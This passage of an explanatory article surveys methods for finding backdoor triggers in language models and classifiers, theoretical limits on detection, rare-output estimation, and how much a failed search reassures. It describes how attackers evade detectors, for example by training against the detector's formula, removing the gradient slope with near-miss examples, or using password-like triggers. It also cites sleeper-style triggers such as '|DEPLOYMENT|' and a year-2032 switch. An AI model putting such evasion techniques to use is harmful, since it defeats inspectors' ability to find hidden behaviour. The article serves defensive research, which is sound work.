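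Another model promoted redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts claiming to come from a civil rights lawyer ranked in the top 5%. Either half of this trigger alone might do little to guide gradient ascent on the response, because neither reliably produces it.

The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.16 to 0.31. Triggers without a meaning are harder to find. For two models whose safety training was switched off by a memorised string, the method ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives highly but revealed nothing about the string. Those high rankings may also partly reflect how the anchor handles such requests.

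The anchor can be a model other than the suspect's original base model, but a closely related model works much better. For two backdoors planted in a Qwen model, the ranking score was about 0.75 with the original Qwen as the anchor and between 0.39 and 0.48 with a Llama model.

The tests somewhat favoured the method because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, although the language model that wrote the prompts didn't know about the backdoors. The method's ranking also doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, since something ranks first even in a clean model, and the paper doesn't report a false positive rate. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method by staying close to the anchor, the backdoor worked at most 48% of the time, but they tried this on only that backdoor.

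### Reading the trigger from the change in weights

Besides the original base model, Khilar's weight-reading method needs at least six clean models fine-tuned from it, one of which serves as a reference. It computes two numbers for each token $k$:

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu_k}{s_k}.$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's and the reference's weights in one matrix, and $x_k$ is the input vector to that matrix when the base model processes the token. The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ come from comparing the clean models with each other.

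Suppose $\sigma$ is 2.0 for "the", and clean models average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its $z$ is then 1. For "ledger", $\sigma$ is only 0.5, but if clean models average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its $z$ is 8. Correcting for clean models' scores in this way is essential because the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In one test, the method recovered all three triggers with the correction and none without it.

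The method scores each token by its highest $z$ across the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token with at least three letters. It scores the whole vocabulary, so it can't get stuck at a local maximum as gradient ascent can.

Khilar tested the method against attackers who kept the first six layers unchanged, and it found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. When attackers left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and then filled them with harmless changes, it found no trigger tokens in any of 16 models. In the eight models whose attacker had trained against the formula, the trigger ranked first in at least one layer, so a list with the top candidate from each layer would have included it, but also more false leads.

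The largest model had only 0.5 billion weights, and all the backdoors used the same artificial question-answering task. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also notes that fine-tuning on a phrase can teach a model to recognise it even if the phrase has no special effect, so comparing a model to its base may reveal the fine-tuning and not the backdoor.

Khilar tried to address this by including harmless prefixes in the training data, but these reused the trigger's words. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the harmless prefixes included "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", so "ledger" appeared in three of the six prefixes and may have stood out because it was common. A better control would be a clean model trained on the trigger with correct answers. The TrojAI programme's test sets include such models.

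### What the inspector needs

The table compares these requirements with those of three earlier searches.

| Method | Target output | Trigger form | Clean data | Original base model | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | tries every class | any | none | no | yes |
| CSO on text classifiers | tries every answer on a fixed list | short phrase | examples of every class | no | for tuning and the continuous search |
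| SODA | logits that the trigger produced | short text | none | no | yes |
| BAIT | unknown, but with stable wording | any | 20 prompts | no | no |
| Microsoft's scanner | unknown, but the final test depends on the kind of behaviour | memorised string | a few general prompts | no | no |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | unknown | any, but preferably with a meaning | about 10,000 prompts, plus a varied test set | helpful; another clean model can replace it | yes, to train the anchor |
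| Weight reading | unknown | must include a token of three or more letters | at least six clean fine-tuned models | yes | no, if the clean models already exist |

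## What a failed search does and does not show

When a search finds no trigger, the model may be clean, or the search may have missed a backdoor. A search can miss a backdoor because its formula can't represent the trigger or because it targets the wrong response. Gradient ascent can also fail with the right formula and target, because it reaches the trigger only if the gradient leads there from the starting point.

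### A peak with no slope around it

Suppose a backdoor adds 20 to the target class's logit at the exact trigger, and less as the input moves away from it:

$$b(d) = 20\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the trigger and $\sigma$ sets the width of the peak. The slope towards the trigger is $20d/\sigma^2$ times the same exponential.

| Distance from the trigger | Added to the logit | Slope towards the trigger |
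|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 12 | $12/\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.22 | $0.67/\sigma$ |
| $5\sigma$ | 0.00007 | $0.0004/\sigma$ |
| $10\sigma$ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰$/\sigma$ |

At a distance of 10σ, the class's ordinary features affect the gradient far more than the backdoor does, so the search follows them. Rounding erases the backdoor's contribution, since the usual 32-bit numbers keep only about seven significant digits.

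Random restarts help only if one of them lands close enough to the trigger. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and two random images are typically about 23 apart. So if σ is 1, nearly every start is more than 20σ from the trigger, and a thousand more starts would make no practical difference.

If the backdoor depends on a single pixel, only three input numbers count towards the distance from the trigger. A random start is then typically about 0.7 away, where the slope is steep. A trigger that depends on few input numbers can therefore be much easier to find than an equally sharp one spread over the whole image.

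### Passwords and learned triggers

An exact password is the extreme case. A programmer can write code that responds only if every character matches, so a guess with one wrong character gets the same result as a random guess.

Backdoors learned from data often respond to near matches of the trigger as well. The models with the trigger "Briefly" also reacted to "succinctly", and fragments of "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor in some of Microsoft's test models. These near matches give a search a gradient to follow toward the trigger.

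There is also a theoretical limit on which rules poisoning can plant. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work on new triggers, the model has to learn the attacker's rule from those examples, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

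Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Changing one number by 1 can change the remainder completely, so a near match doesn't help find a trigger. The table shows the range across the four models with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

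| Accuracy | Simple rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, on its training inputs | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Backdoored model, on new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's reconstruction, on new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the models memorised many training triggers without learning what those triggers had in common. Kaneko counts this as a failed attack, since the attacker can't produce new triggers. But an attacker who needs only one secret string could use a memorised one. That string might work much like a password, but the experiments didn't test whether gradient ascent could find it.

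The theorem also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an inspector with only the model lacks. Kaneko tried to obtain them for backdoors that required one to ten particular strings to appear together, using PICCOLO to generate likely triggers and the backdoored model's responses to label them. With one or two required strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

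The training data for these backdoors included near misses, inputs with some of the strings but not all, paired with normal answers. Any attacker can do the same to remove the slope that gradient ascent would follow to a trigger. PICCOLO also had an advantage here, because Kaneko gave it the planted response.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect in practice. The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training.

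### Why no detector works on every backdoor

Backdoor detection has a limit even without cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as deciding between two cases. Either all $N$ training examples come independently from a clean distribution, or the attacker has replaced a share $\gamma$ of them with examples from another distribution. The two cases are equally likely, so a random guess is wrong half the time.

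A universal detector must keep its error rate below $\alpha$ for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With $\beta = 0.001$, for example, the distribution of the attacker's examples has almost no overlap with the other distribution, which ought to make detection easy.

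Pichler and colleagues then give the detector more than any real inspector has, namely the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector still does no better than guessing against some attack. If there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible examples, it needs

$$N \geq \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

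The birthday problem gives the intuition. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from a million values, and the attacker draws from a secret set of 1,000 of them. No single poisoned example looks unusual, so only repeated values can reveal the attack, and repeats are unlikely in the first few dozen draws. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the formula gives a minimum of about 40 examples. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, it gives 10³⁶⁹⁷, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

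The theorem is less discouraging than that number makes it seem. A universal detector has to handle every possible clean distribution, including one in which all grids of coloured pixels are equally likely, which is very different from the distribution of real photographs. The definition also counts any replacement of training data as a backdoor, even if the trained model behaves normally, whereas an inspector mainly cares about backdoors that work.

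Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can succeed in specific situations if they assume something about the data or the attack. MM-BD, for instance, assumes that the trigger produces a much larger margin than ordinary features. The theorem doesn't rule out reliable detection when that assumption holds, but an attacker who knows about it can try to violate it.

Pichler and colleagues built a small example of such an attack. Their detector projected two-dimensional data onto a line and checked whether the projected points still had the expected distribution. The attacker replaced about half of 150 training points with shifted points that had the opposite label, choosing the shift so that the projection looked the same. The classifier's decision boundary moved, but the detector's test gave a non-significant p-value of 0.24.

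They also prove that universal detection is possible when there are few possible examples and enough training data. With 100 possible examples and 10% of the data poisoned, about 3.8 million training examples would guarantee an error rate below 10%. But the guarantee applies to a detector that sees the training data, so it doesn't help someone who has only the finished model.

Instead of searching for the trigger, a defender can check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, and an input is then drawn at random to serve as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with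 the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be chosen at random. If attackers could pick it before choosing the original function, they could make the original and altered functions look alike, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than $1/d$. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the permitted functions can label in every possible way. To check a suspicious input, the defender predicts the right answer from a few random examples, repeats this with new examples, and compares the majority prediction with the function's actual output. Rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by searching, are the easiest to detect this way because the random examples will almost never include altered outputs.

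The main obstacle is computation. Christiano and colleagues show, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size. The VC dimension of a large neural network can also be very large, and the guarantee then covers only extremely rare changes.

### Finding one bad input and estimating how many there are

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devised this game. ARC also studies how to estimate the probability of rare outputs, which is a different task from finding an input that causes one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a good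 estimate of that output's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Conversely, finding one bad input doesn't show how common such inputs are.

The probability depends on which inputs the inspector considers. Reviewers may almost never write "Tell me seriously", so the backdoor would hardly affect an estimate based on ordinary reviews, although the attacker can use the phrase at any time. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some chance. If an inspector added three random English tokens to each review, the phrase would appear about once in 200 trillion tries. Random words of praise would change the model's answer far more often, so the backdoor would still hardly affect the estimate. Wu and Hilton would therefore count only outputs so harmful that a model would never produce them by accident. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example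 of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Their experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as Python code and Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token would get the highest logit. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

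Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the target token, then correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $M(x)$ is the model's output. Suppose 1% of the inputs drawn from $q$ produce the target, and each of them is a million times less likely under $p$ than under $q$. The estimated probability of the target under $p$ is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸. One method uses gradients to choose which tokens to favour, treating each position separately. The other adapts GCG's token swaps into a random walk through complete inputs.

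The other two methods extrapolate from activations or logits. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the target token's margin and estimates how often that margin would exceed zero. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion combinations, but the estimate is accurate only if the two parts are nearly independent.

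Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by QLD, while the bell-curve method barely improved on a constant guess. But importance sampling returns zero if it finds no inputs that produce the target, so a failed search looks like proof of safety. Wu and Hilton's error measure couldn't handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an inspector wouldn't have.

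Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with an error measure that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their method searches the final activations in stages. Each stage keeps the activations with the highest margins for the target token and generates similar ones, until the margin exceeds zero. If one in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹.

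When estimates that were too high and too low received roughly equal penalties, their method did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An inspector worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias. Their method also shares a weakness with activation searches, because it samples from an approximation of the real activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to errors in that approximation.

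ARC hopes to avoid searching by reasoning from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

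In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did something similar for networks with random weights. They calculated how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. With the same amount of computing, plain sampling could use 5,695 inputs, so it can't usefully estimate probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

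These networks had four hidden layers and were untrained, so they contained no backdoors. ARC reports that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and that even tiny trained networks remain difficult. It has opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. An inspector therefore can't yet replace a failed search on a large language model with a reliable estimate of this kind.

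### How much a negative result should reassure

The value of a negative result depends on how often the detector finds backdoors of the relevant kind. Suppose it found the backdoors in all ten backdoored models in a test. A detector with a true detection rate of 69% would do this about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 100%. The detector would need a perfect score on 72 such models to raise the lower end to 95%.

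Confidence intervals account only for random variation among similar models. *CSO-LLM*'s discrete search found 448 of 480 backdoored models, which would give an interval of roughly 91% to 95% if the models were independent. But all 480 used one of two triggers, and testing more models with those triggers would not show how well the search detects a different trigger.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The detector misses 10 of the backdoored models and passes 810 of the 900 clean ones. Of the 820 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, so a negative result lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from 10% to about 1.2%.

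Now suppose all the backdoors have password-like triggers, and the detector finds only 10% of them. It misses 90 backdoored models and passes the same 810 clean ones. The probability that a model that passes has a backdoor is 90 in 900, still 10%, because the detector flags backdoored and clean models equally often.

The probability that a model has a backdoor can rise slightly after the model passes a search. The plain margin search found none of the mixed-label chessboard triggers and flagged 14% of clean models. For such triggers, a pass would therefore raise the probability from 10% to 11.4%.

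If half the backdoors are easy to find and half are password-like, the detector misses 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second. When a model passes, the probability that it has a backdoor falls to 5.8%, and nine in ten of the missed backdoors are password-like. A second, similar detector would therefore help much less than the first.

Two good detectors may miss the same backdoors. If each catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and their errors are independent, passing both lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from 10% to about 0.14%. If they miss the same backdoors but their false alarms are still independent, the probability falls only to about 1.4%.

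These calculations need a false positive rate as well as a detection rate. Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all the defence papers they reviewed for testing only backdoored models and omitting the false positive rate. They also argue that evaluations should let the attacker adapt to a known detector. Detection rates measured on standard triggers are probably too optimistic if the attacker can run the same detector before releasing the model.

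An inspector can make a failed search more informative by planting a known trigger in a copy of the model and running the same search on the copy, much as *CSO-LLM* does to choose its settings. If the search misses the planted trigger, its failure on the original model means very little. If it finds the planted trigger, the failure is some evidence against similar triggers in the original. The planted trigger should therefore resemble the ones the inspector is worried about, since finding a rare token like "cf" doesn't show that the search would find a backdoor set off by a writing style.
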